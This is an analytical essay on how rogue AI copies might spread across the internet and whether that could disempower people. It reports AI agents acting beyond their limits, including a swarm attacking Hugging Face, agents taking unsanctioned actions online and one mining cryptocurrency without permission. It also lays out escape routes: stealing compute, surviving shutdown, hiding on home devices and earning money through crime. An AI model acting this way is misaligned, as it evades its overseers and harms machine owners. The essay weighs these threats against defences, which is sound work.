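# Rogue AI spreading across the internet: how control could be lost, and what would turn that into human disempowerment

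## What it means for AI to spread outside anyone's control

Rogue proliferation is the spread of running AI systems across computer networks without the permission of their developer or the machines' owners. In the scenario that worries researchers, an AI system copies itself onto other people's computers, and the copies acquire more computing power and multiply until the owners, and the institutions that depend on those machines, can no longer direct or stop what runs there.

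AI spreading outside anyone's control was a specialist's topic until the summer of 2026. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers were most alarmed that runaway bots had got onto the internet and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face could seize computers across the internet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) gives his timescale as six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

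An AI taking over the internet could mean that it runs on a great many machines, that it runs on them and their owners cannot get them back, or that it uses them to rule the people who depend on them. These outcomes are very different, and some of the disagreement about the danger seems to come from confusing them.

### What a copy is and what it needs

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training is a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model's output is good enough. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models without having to steal them.

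The hardware is usually the harder part. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which normally must all fit in fast memory while the model runs. The processors that data centres use for AI have roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes of this memory each, so one copy needs at least four of them and possibly more than a dozen. A model with eight billion weights needs only about eight gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. An ordinary office computer can therefore run a weak model but not a strong one.

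A model's weights do nothing unless software runs them. A chatbot takes a message, returns text and waits, while an agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes the difference as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, which the analysis calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. For example, a chatbot asked why a website is down will offer guesses, but an agent with the right access can read the error records, change a setting, check whether the page loads, and try something else if it does not.

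So there are two ways to copy an agent. One is to copy everything, including the weights, onto hardware that can run the model. The other is to copy only the harness, which then uses an account to call the model in the developer's data centre. The harness is small and easy to copy, but the developer can cut off its access to the model by closing the account.

Programs that spread by themselves are much older than AI agents. A worm is software that exploits a weakness in a machine to install itself, then spreads from there to other machines. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control, typically used to send spam or flood a website with traffic, and defenders often fight one by seizing the servers that issue its orders. A conventional worm repeats the method its author gave it, so it stops spreading once owners have repaired the weakness it exploits. An AI agent that spread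 this way could try a different approach after a failure, but it would also be far larger. The Slammer worm of 2003, one of the fastest ever to spread, was 376 bytes long, and a one-terabyte model is more than two billion times that size.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

News coverage tends to call all of this "rogue AI". In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) complains that this leads people to talk past each other, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others. Sourbut separates four types of activity.

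Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut estimates that it costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but considers it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses. Breaking out means that an AI system gets past the limits of the environment in which its developer runs it. In a full escape, the model ends up running on hardware the developer does not control. In infiltration from inside, an AI system acts against the organisation it works within, possibly the company that built it, without having to break out.

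By October 2026, when Sourbut was writing, AI systems had broken into and out of computer systems. Full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". Sourbut's running example is the attack on Hugging Face, but there were others. Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found agents taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Mythos agent took most of the actions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, grades loss of control on a scale. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer at Level 2. In each, a model went past its boundaries and acted against real systems without anyone specifically authorising it.

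These incidents are serious, but they don't include what matters most here, which is the developer losing the ability to stop the agent. An agent that has broken out of its test environment and into another company's servers may still be running on its developer's machines, and the developer can stop it by shutting them down. After a full escape, shutting down those machines would no longer stop the agent.

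*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. This means copies of an AI running without authorisation, either on the internet or inside the developer's own data centres. The distinction is useful because an AI system could also do great harm while running where its developer had put it.

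### Three levels of control

Administrative control is the practical ability of those responsible for a system to see, direct and stop what runs on it. A legal right to switch off a machine is not enough, because the owner may not know that anything on it needs to be stopped.

This control exists at three levels. A developer controls a copy of an AI when they can see what it is doing, change its instructions and shut it down. An owner controls a machine when they can do the same for whatever runs on it. An institution controls a function, such as paying benefits, when its staff can tell who is owed money, send the payments and stop the wrong ones.

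One level can fail while the others hold. Suppose a thief runs stolen weights on rented servers. The developer has lost control of that copy, but the company that owns the servers can still shut it down. Or suppose an agent hijacks a benefits office's computers while relying on a model in the developer's data centre. The office has lost control of its machines, but the developer can still cut off the agent's access to the model, and payments may still go out if a bank agrees to repeat last month's. The office's machines could also all be working while the records on them have become so unreliable that nobody can tell who is owed what.

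Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation could lose control of AI agents without noticing. It deploys agents that run for long periods and can hand tasks to other agents. If some of them become able to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, then copies that the organisation believes it has decommissioned keep running as a "shadow population", using resources and taking actions. Outsiders can still attribute those actions to the organisation, but nobody oversees them, and on the open internet nobody has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. The deploying organisation, here in the developer's place, first loses control over the copies. Where copies run on computers whose owners don't know about them, those owners also lose control over their machines.

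An organisation can guard against this by capping how many agents it runs and how much they may spend, or by choosing a model too weak to replicate. Reid and colleagues admit that working out how weak the model must be is more a job for AI companies and safety researchers.

They infer that a shadow population is possible from how agents work, but offer no actual case of one. The closest direct evidence comes from inside companies and is mildly reassuring. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with 32 people in senior roles at 27 organisations. Staff were using unapproved AI almost everywhere, but as a chatbot, and the interviewees knew of no unapproved agents. "It's just chat," one of them said. But managers can only report the agents they know about, so the interviews would miss any that nobody had noticed. Tracing agents to the people behind them is hard even in public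 view. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.

How large could a hidden population become? *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) has a simple model of this for a single organisation. With ordinary unapproved software, employees add new items at some rate, the organisation retires a fixed share each month, and the stock levels off. Agents change the sum because some of the items can produce further items. Once every employee uses an unapproved agent, the stock per employee settles at

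ρ / (δ − σφ)

where ρ is the number of items each employee creates per month, δ is the share that disappears each month, φ is the share of items that are themselves agents, and σ is the number of new items each such agent produces per month.

If ρ = 0.5, a value the paper uses, and a tenth of the stock disappears each month, the stock settles at 5 items per employee without reproduction. If four items in ten are agents and each produces one new item every five months, reproduction adds 8% to the stock each month, and the stock settles at 25 items per employee. If six in ten are agents, reproduction adds 12%, which exceeds the 10% removed, and the stock grows without limit. The only difference between these two cases is the share of items that are agents. The model concerns office software, not agents that evade removal, but the same comparison of reproduction and removal rates applies to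 a population of copies on the internet.

### From lost machines to lost power

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to direct its own institutions and to regain that ability. The part about regaining it matters most. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for what to do after an AI system has begun operating outside human control, borrows a definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries back. That definition also covers both whether systems operate outside anyone's control and whether people can get control back. But it is about control of AI systems, and copies of a system could be beyond anyone's control on part of the internet while governments, banks and hospitals carried on much as before.

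The WannaCry worm shows that people can lose control of many computers without being disempowered. In May 2017 it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and several sent ambulances elsewhere. For a few days the owners of those machines had effectively no control over them. Staff used pen and paper, technicians restored the computers, and the emergency was over within about a week. The same people ran the health service throughout. An outbreak would count as disempowerment only if the damage outlasted such repairs and reached the people and organisations that carry them out.

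Getting from one running copy to such an outcome takes roughly six steps:

1. An AI system can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy can do the same.
2. Something sets the copying off. This is the question of motive, and the answer could be a goal of the system's own, a side effect of some task, or a person's instruction.
3. The copies get compute, meaning the processors, memory and running time they need, and keep getting it.
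4. The population grows faster than developers, owners and governments remove it.
5. The spread damages institutions, so that they lose functions and not only machines.
6. The damage lasts, because people can no longer rebuild what they have lost or take back the decisions.

If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. At 90% per step, it would be about 53%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the outcome. Disaster could also come by other routes. For example, copies inside an AI company's data centres would already have their compute, and a state could use AI as a weapon without losing control of it.

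There are four views of the danger these steps pose. The first is that a spreading AI population could become strong enough to overpower human institutions. The second is that such a population would be expensive to sustain, and that defenders could see and contain it. The third is that escaped copies could survive but not win, and that the greater danger lies inside the AI companies. The fourth is that competition among the copies would cause the harm without any of them planning it.

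## The view that a spreading AI population could overpower human institutions

The idea that AI systems could overpower humanity by force of numbers predates the incidents of 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes. By "defeat", he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

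Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity, and leaves the question of why they might attack to other essays. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He argues that if such an attack could succeed against the whole world, people should be worried even before anyone has explained why AI systems would attempt it.

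Older versions of the argument relied on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system far cleverer than any human, which could invent new weapons, manipulate people and make plans that nobody would anticipate. Karnofsky doesn't reject this argument, but he thinks the danger would remain without superintelligence. The AI he imagines can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and about as well, but has the advantage that there could be a great many copies of it.

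### How many copies one training run could pay for

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same computation would buy:

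10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the model could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces (including reserves), and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends on how much compute training takes relative to running a copy. If a copy needed ten times as much compute to run, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the compute used for the same training run could run about 30 million copies. If a copy needed 10¹³ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, closer to the size of recent ones, would provide enough compute for about 3 million copies, still more than the number of active soldiers in any army.

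Karnofsky argues that the first population of AI copies could grow by earning money, renting more hardware, and researching ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks this could lead to billions of copies and an economy at least as big as the human one. He compares this to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He says people would take that threat seriously, so they should also take AI without bodies seriously.

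But this estimate is based on the developer's computing power, and an escaped copy would start with almost none. Running 300 million of Karnofsky's copies at once would take about 30 million data-centre processors, if each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second and never sat idle. The 300 million figure is therefore an estimate of how many copies an AI company could run in its own data centres, and a population spreading on other people's machines might not reach that size.

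### Surviving the off switch

People could respond to an attack by AI systems by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees this would make things harder for the AI systems, because most servers are in a few places that people could shut down or attack. The AI systems would need what he calls a headquarters, which is property where they could run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment without interference. He suggests they could recruit human allies to help. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies might deter people from attacking it, as many small countries deter attacks today.

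He also considers a world in which people have been cautious and run very few human-level AI systems, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Most of the computing power that could run such systems would be doing something else, so a single escaped system would have little competition for it. It could make a few copies of itself, earn money, pay for more servers and keep growing this way.

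This second world is closer to rogue proliferation, but it doesn't describe late 2026 well. Companies already run AI on an enormous scale, and an escaped system would have to compete with paying customers for the same processors. The attackers' weakness also differs between the two worlds. Copies scattered across the internet are harder to find than copies in a developer's data centre, but they lack the data centre's plentiful compute.

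Karnofsky thinks rival AI systems would not keep each other in check if they collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The balance of power would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people. His argument rests mostly on that condition, which he assumes rather than defends. He says in a footnote that AI systems could coordinate by, for example, emailing each other, but this shows only that they could communicate, not that they would agree. Copies of one model share the same weights and may well behave alike. Models from rival companies are less certain to do so, and if half of them sided with people, the AI population would strengthen the human side as much as the opposing one.

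Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The comparison seems less worrying to me than he intends, because a revolution usually has many people on its side. Almost nobody would gain from an AI conquest, so resistance to one should be broader.

### Amodei's forecast

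Dario Amodei reached a similar conclusion about numbers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. He wrote that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

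Amodei thinks the key question is whether an AI population would choose to overpower human institutions. He rejects the argument that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, seek power. He worries that because training is unpredictable, models will develop strange behaviours, some of which could be persistent, coherent and destructive. He says that nothing in his essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

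Amodei is more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm, meaning a group of agents working together, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The forecast is only about what a swarm could do, and the period it covers begins in March 2027.

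Amodei gives two reasons. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. That attack did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning the same gap between what its developers intended and what it did, could have been catastrophic.

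The attack is good evidence for the misalignment half of this argument, but much weaker evidence that a swarm could soon hold the entire internet. To do that, the swarm would have to break into a vast range of systems, find the compute to keep running and survive attempts to remove it. Faster progress makes each of these more likely, but we can't infer from it how soon they could happen. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) points out that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen.

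In the forecast, Amodei gives no probability and doesn't specify what share of machines would count as the entire internet, how long a botnet must last to be persistent, or whether the agents would run on the hijacked machines or in a data centre that someone could shut down. His damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is also oddly low for a literal takeover, since Sourbut estimates that ordinary break-ins already cost trillions of dollars a year. Either Amodei means something less than the loss of the whole internet, or his figure covers only the early losses.

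Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It recaps the September plan for slowing AI development but doesn't return to the botnet before the proposals for legislation. The Axios report on it, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), mentions no new date or damage figure, so the September wording appears to be current. According to Lotz, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

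Amodei believes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". So people who agree that AI could overpower humanity can still disagree a lot about how avoidable that is.

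Supporting Amodei's plan also does not mean accepting his forecast. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, but the post that Franzen quotes does not mention a botnet. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He wrote his essay before joining, but he and Amodei are no longer independent voices.

### Outside hardware and "good enough" agents

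Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described to the Associated Press how an AI system might get beyond its developer's reach. A system that bends the rules to accomplish some goal could find a way to run on a cloud provider's hardware, where the developer could no longer turn it off. The system might be paying for the service itself, or the people paying might not know it was there. Aguirre said it could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting hold of money, such as Bitcoin.

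This path depends on the cloud provider remaining unaware or unwilling to act, since the provider can still switch off its own machines. It doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies or a plan to overthrow anyone. Money would let the system replace the hardware it lost. Aguirre is more cautious about what would follow. He said an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, and he found it easier to imagine a human adversary using AI to attack critical infrastructure for ransom or for geopolitical reasons.

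Some security executives think agents could do serious harm without being especially clever. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already do "many billions in damage", because compromising just a few widely used software providers would have a global effect.

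An accident in 2024 supports Madduluri's point about software providers. A cybersecurity firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to the Associated Press. A swarm that reached a similar supplier might do as much damage or more. But other specialists whom Sabin interviewed thought that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive.

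### Damage, control of machines and control of society

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that AI agents could do extensive damage, that they could keep control of a great many machines despite efforts to remove them, and that they could control society, which would amount to disempowerment.

Large damage and lasting control of machines can each happen without the other. The faulty software update of 2024 did large damage, but the owners of the machines got them working again. A botnet that sends spam for years has lasting control of its machines but does fairly little harm. Neither amounts to control of society while governments, courts and armies still answer to people.

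| | Large damage | Lasting control of machines | Control of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Yes | Yes, as a means of winning | Yes, if AI systems coordinate against people |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Not the main concern, since the AI runs in a data centre | Yes, if the AI chose to |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes, hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, possibly within 6 to 12 months | Not in the botnet forecast |
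| Aguirre, to the Associated Press | Yes, more readily with a human adversary | Yes | No |
| Nelson and Madduluri, in Sabin | Yes | No | No |

Only Karnofsky describes how AI systems might get from controlling machines to holding power. In his account, they use the machines to obtain money, research, human allies and eventually weapons. He also expects AI systems that people were relying on elsewhere to join in. A botnet without these things could be very expensive to deal with but still unable to govern anyone.

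Amodei's September 2027 date is for the botnet, not for AI being able to take over the world. His claim about taking over the world, in the other essay, is about a country of geniuses, which he thought in January might be one or two years away "although it could also be considerably further out".

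## The view that such a population would be costly, visible and containable

Professional network defenders quickly criticized Amodei's botnet forecast. They accept that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper, but Sabin reports that AI attackers still mostly use tactics defenders know well. On this view, an outbreak could be nasty, but people would notice it and clean it up, as they did with earlier worms.

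### One internet, many kinds of network

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, doubts that a single takeover of the internet is a clear idea. The internet runs on many different networks and technologies, and a flaw in the software one company uses doesn't help an attacker break into a company that uses different software. Dhamani told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally.

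The history of worms supports this argument. In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf recalls that early worms could reach 10% or more of the internet's machines within hours. Such outbreaks later became rare, partly because the internet became less uniform. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two big worms of 2017, used the same flaw, which attackers could exploit reliably only on older versions of Windows.

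Variety among machines is less of an obstacle to software that can work out a different attack for each one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a worm. On an isolated network of 33 mixed machines, it copied itself to an average of 62% of them within a week. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers used a deliberately vulnerable network and did not try to hide the worm. The internet also joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, and the experiment, which used only one, didn't measure how often a worm would get from one to another.

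Dhamani's argument works well against a complete takeover, but it does much less to rule out a population that holds 2% of the world's machines. That would already be an emergency if some of those machines were in hospitals and banks.

### Lee's leash

Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer and chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. He argues that an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little once the devices are infected, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and compute for as long as it operates. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch what they do and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, no company can cut them off, but the attacker has to pay for the compute. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee told Sabin.

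Safeguards on commercial models seem to work, at least in the sense that attackers try to avoid them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that in a number of cases malicious users had switched to open-source models after running into the safeguards on the company's Claude model.

The other half is weaker, because attackers can steal compute instead of buying it. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, hijacked machines with suitable processors ran the model both for themselves and for copies on weaker machines. The attacker paid nothing for each additional infection, and there was no commercial AI service to shut off. This directly answers Lee, as long as there are enough suitable processors to steal. But the owners of the hijacked machines still bear the cost. The owner of an expensive AI processor will probably notice when it is busy with someone else's work, whereas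 few people check what their home router is doing.

The price of renting compute wouldn't by itself stop a population of copies that was good at crime. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of a data-centre processor that can run a small but capable model at $1–2 an hour, so a thousand copies running for a year would cost roughly $9–18 million. Rohlf gives the average ransomware payment in 2024 as about $5 million, so two to four successful extortions would cover that cost.

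Lee's argument is stronger as a claim about visibility. A population that rents compute has a supplier, which has a record of the customer and can close the account. This does not apply to a botnet of hijacked routers, which has no supplier.

### Few machines can host the strongest models

John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist who studies how to control what AI models do, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon. He said the fear would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. He could then imagine people shutting down copies in one place while others appeared in Russia, out of reach. But he called that scenario "completely unrealistic" because the smartest current models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure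 can host them.

The evidence Thickstun asked for already existed. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had shown in experiments that small open-weight models could break into other machines and set up working copies of themselves there. The most successful model, which had 27 billion weights and ran on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. In one run it spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India without human help, which is close to what he described.

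So self-replication is possible, but Thickstun's point about hardware still applies to the strongest models. Air and colleagues tested leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these copied an open-weight model's files because they had no access to their own weights. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need.

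Hardware constrains small models too. Air and colleagues concede that few internet-facing servers have suitable processors. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both reachable and easy enough to break into. They didn't test this step, because they told the agent which machine to attack.

A population might get around the shortage by using household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as TV boxes. Nobody could switch off such a population from one central point, but it would be very weak. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on this research, a botnet of two million such devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common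 data-centre processor. Renting that much would cost $100–160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Zhou and Freeman add that the population might take days to double.

Thickstun's objection will probably weaken with time. In the Palisade tests, the 27-billion-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. It did far better than Claude Opus 4, a leading model of May 2025, which succeeded in only 6% of attempts. This is only one task, but if the pattern is general, in a year or so small models will be able to do much of what only the strongest can do now. Even if few machines could still host the strongest models, that might then offer little protection. However, defenders would also have better models by then.

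### Defenders with the same tools

Rohlf makes the best case for the defenders. He expects AI to help them significantly and attackers only marginally, for two reasons. A model that can find flaws in software can also help fix them, and he expects people to use it that way as soon as it exists. Defenders can also study their own systems closely, while a remote attacker usually can't see enough of a system to find its deeper flaws.

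He points out that defenders have beaten worms before. Software became harder to exploit, owners installed patches sooner, and organised groups learned to neutralise outbreaks as they happened. But some of his other reasons for the decline of worms have little to do with defence. Criminals and spies came to prefer stealth, and good software flaws became too valuable to use on something as easily noticed as a worm. Those were choices made by human attackers, and an AI population might choose differently.

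The experiments so far have not included a real defence. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Fortune (2026) that companies have monitoring, authentication barriers and other controls that could dramatically change Guan and colleagues' results. Air and colleagues likewise say that each of their own targets had a single planted flaw and no defensive layers. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper notes that dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen passwords and patching would still block the worm's spread.

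AI copies should also be easier to spot than ordinary malware because they are much larger. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Those places also have the best hardware to steal, so the traffic may stand out least where a copy would gain the most. A large download to a home device such as a TV box is unusual, but nobody is watching for it.

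Containment also depends on how quickly defenders patch. One expert warned in Fortune that organisations which patch "on human timelines" will increasingly fall behind. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model was trained. Slower attacks can work too. WannaCry struck months after a patch was available, when many owners had still not installed it. Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but the Associated Press reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years.

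In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a future internet full of attacking and defending AI agents. He expects neither side to win outright, and says people may have to release agents of their own to act like white blood cells. This would be a form of containment, though it seems to mean keeping rogue agents in check indefinitely rather than eliminating them.

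Better defence should protect the average machine fairly well, which makes a takeover of the whole internet unlikely. It will do less for the worst-maintained machines, and a population of rogue AIs could survive on those. That would still be worrying if those machines belong to hospitals and waterworks.

### The missing steps

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained to Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality.

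The journalist Andrew Sharp makes this complaint at greater length in *Some of All Fears* (2026). He considers AI leaders' fears vague and unfalsifiable, and says the leaders assume people will be powerless to step in or invent solutions. For example, a story in which AI wipes out the banks' records has to account for the backups that most large financial institutions keep disconnected from any network. He also thinks Amodei has a record of excessive warnings. In 2019, Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. In 2025, he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

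A forecaster's poor record is a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't show that this particular forecast is wrong. It is also early to count the jobs warning as a miss, since it is only about eighteen months old. Amodei's forecast is loosely worded, but it has a date, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong.

The evidence behind the forecast also has gaps. Sabin notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test, for which OpenAI had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the episode negligence. They may well be right, but a real escape could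 also begin with negligence.

Notch's complaint is fair as a criticism of Amodei, who gave few specifics, but less so of Karnofsky, who describes how AI systems might go from running on servers to holding power, though he assumes some of the hardest parts. Since the spring of 2026 there has also been laboratory evidence for the copying step. There is still no such evidence that AI systems could find enough machines on the open internet, keep them for months, and survive a determined effort at removal.

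Two years earlier, Rohlf had complained that writing about AI replication rarely drew on computer science fundamentals, the history of similar software or economics, and he tried to provide a more careful analysis. An agent might copy itself in case a hardware failure stopped it from finishing its task, but it would then have to pay for the copies. Rohlf thinks freelance work and rewards for reporting software flaws could cover the running costs, though probably not the cost of training new models. Crime pays far better, but it attracts the police and security researchers.

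He concedes that the threat of arrest, which deters at least some human criminals, would probably not deter an AI agent. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he writes. Police could still arrest any people who launched the agents or helped them. If there were no such people, defenders would have to rely on removing the copies and cutting off their money and compute.

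Rohlf concluded in October 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. To seize control, he wrote, an AI would need either the ability to break into systems in real time, which no existing model had, or the ability to earn money and spend it on resources by itself. By the middle of 2026, models had shown the beginnings of the first ability against easy targets. Live Science mentions a possible early sign of the second. Researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Neither development is close to seizing control, but it is no longer safe to assume that existing models lack the first ability.

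### What would count against this view

In May 2026 O'Reilly said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that, as far as he knew, nobody had used local language models to spread malware in this way outside a laboratory. One such outbreak would not refute the sceptics. If owners and cloud companies cleaned it up within a few weeks, it would have gone much as the sceptics expect.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a population of copies that kept growing for months after defenders had learned to recognise it, on compute it had stolen or bought. A laboratory could get weaker evidence much sooner by releasing a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built into an isolated copy of a well-run company's network, with current patches, working monitoring and staff trying to stop it. If the worm still reached most of the machines, that would cast serious doubt on the sceptics' argument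 from better defences. If it stalled after the first few, they would have direct evidence for their view, which they currently lack.

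## The view that escaped copies could survive but not win, and that the greater danger is inside AI companies

The security specialists who doubt Amodei's forecast mostly expect defenders to find rogue copies and remove them. Some AI safety researchers are less confident of that, and think a population of copies could survive on the margins of society but would be too small and too poor to defeat anyone. They worry more about AI systems that never leave the companies that built them.

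This view took shape in a debate on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss each other's work. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) started the debate. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain the resources it needs and adapt to attempts to stop it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, proposed testing whether a copy can reliably earn enough to rent the processor it runs on, for example $1 an hour. A copy that earns more than its rent can eventually pay for another copy, so the population grows exponentially. Segerie expected the growth to level off, but thought that by then the copies might be as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus, because people would already be sharing the model's file and could restart it, some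 copies could lie dormant, and switching off the internet would cut the supply lines that feed cities. If the system could also hide and resist shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%, partly because he expected competition to favour copies that preserve themselves.

### The trouble with living in hiding

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, answered that ARA was "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that the copies would constantly be dodging people trying to find them and shut them down. AI companies would keep improving their models, and the copies would have to improve just as fast to stay relevant, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would have to fool the police as well.

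Suppose a leading company has 10% of the world's AI processors and the rogue population has 1%. Other things being equal, the company can do as much computation for research in one month as the copies can in ten. So even if the copies kept improving, they would fall further behind.

Ngo agreed that superintelligent systems could do all of this, and that it would be "pretty terrible". His argument covers only models that are roughly as capable as people or slightly more so. This restriction matters more now than it did in 2024, because models have improved so much since.

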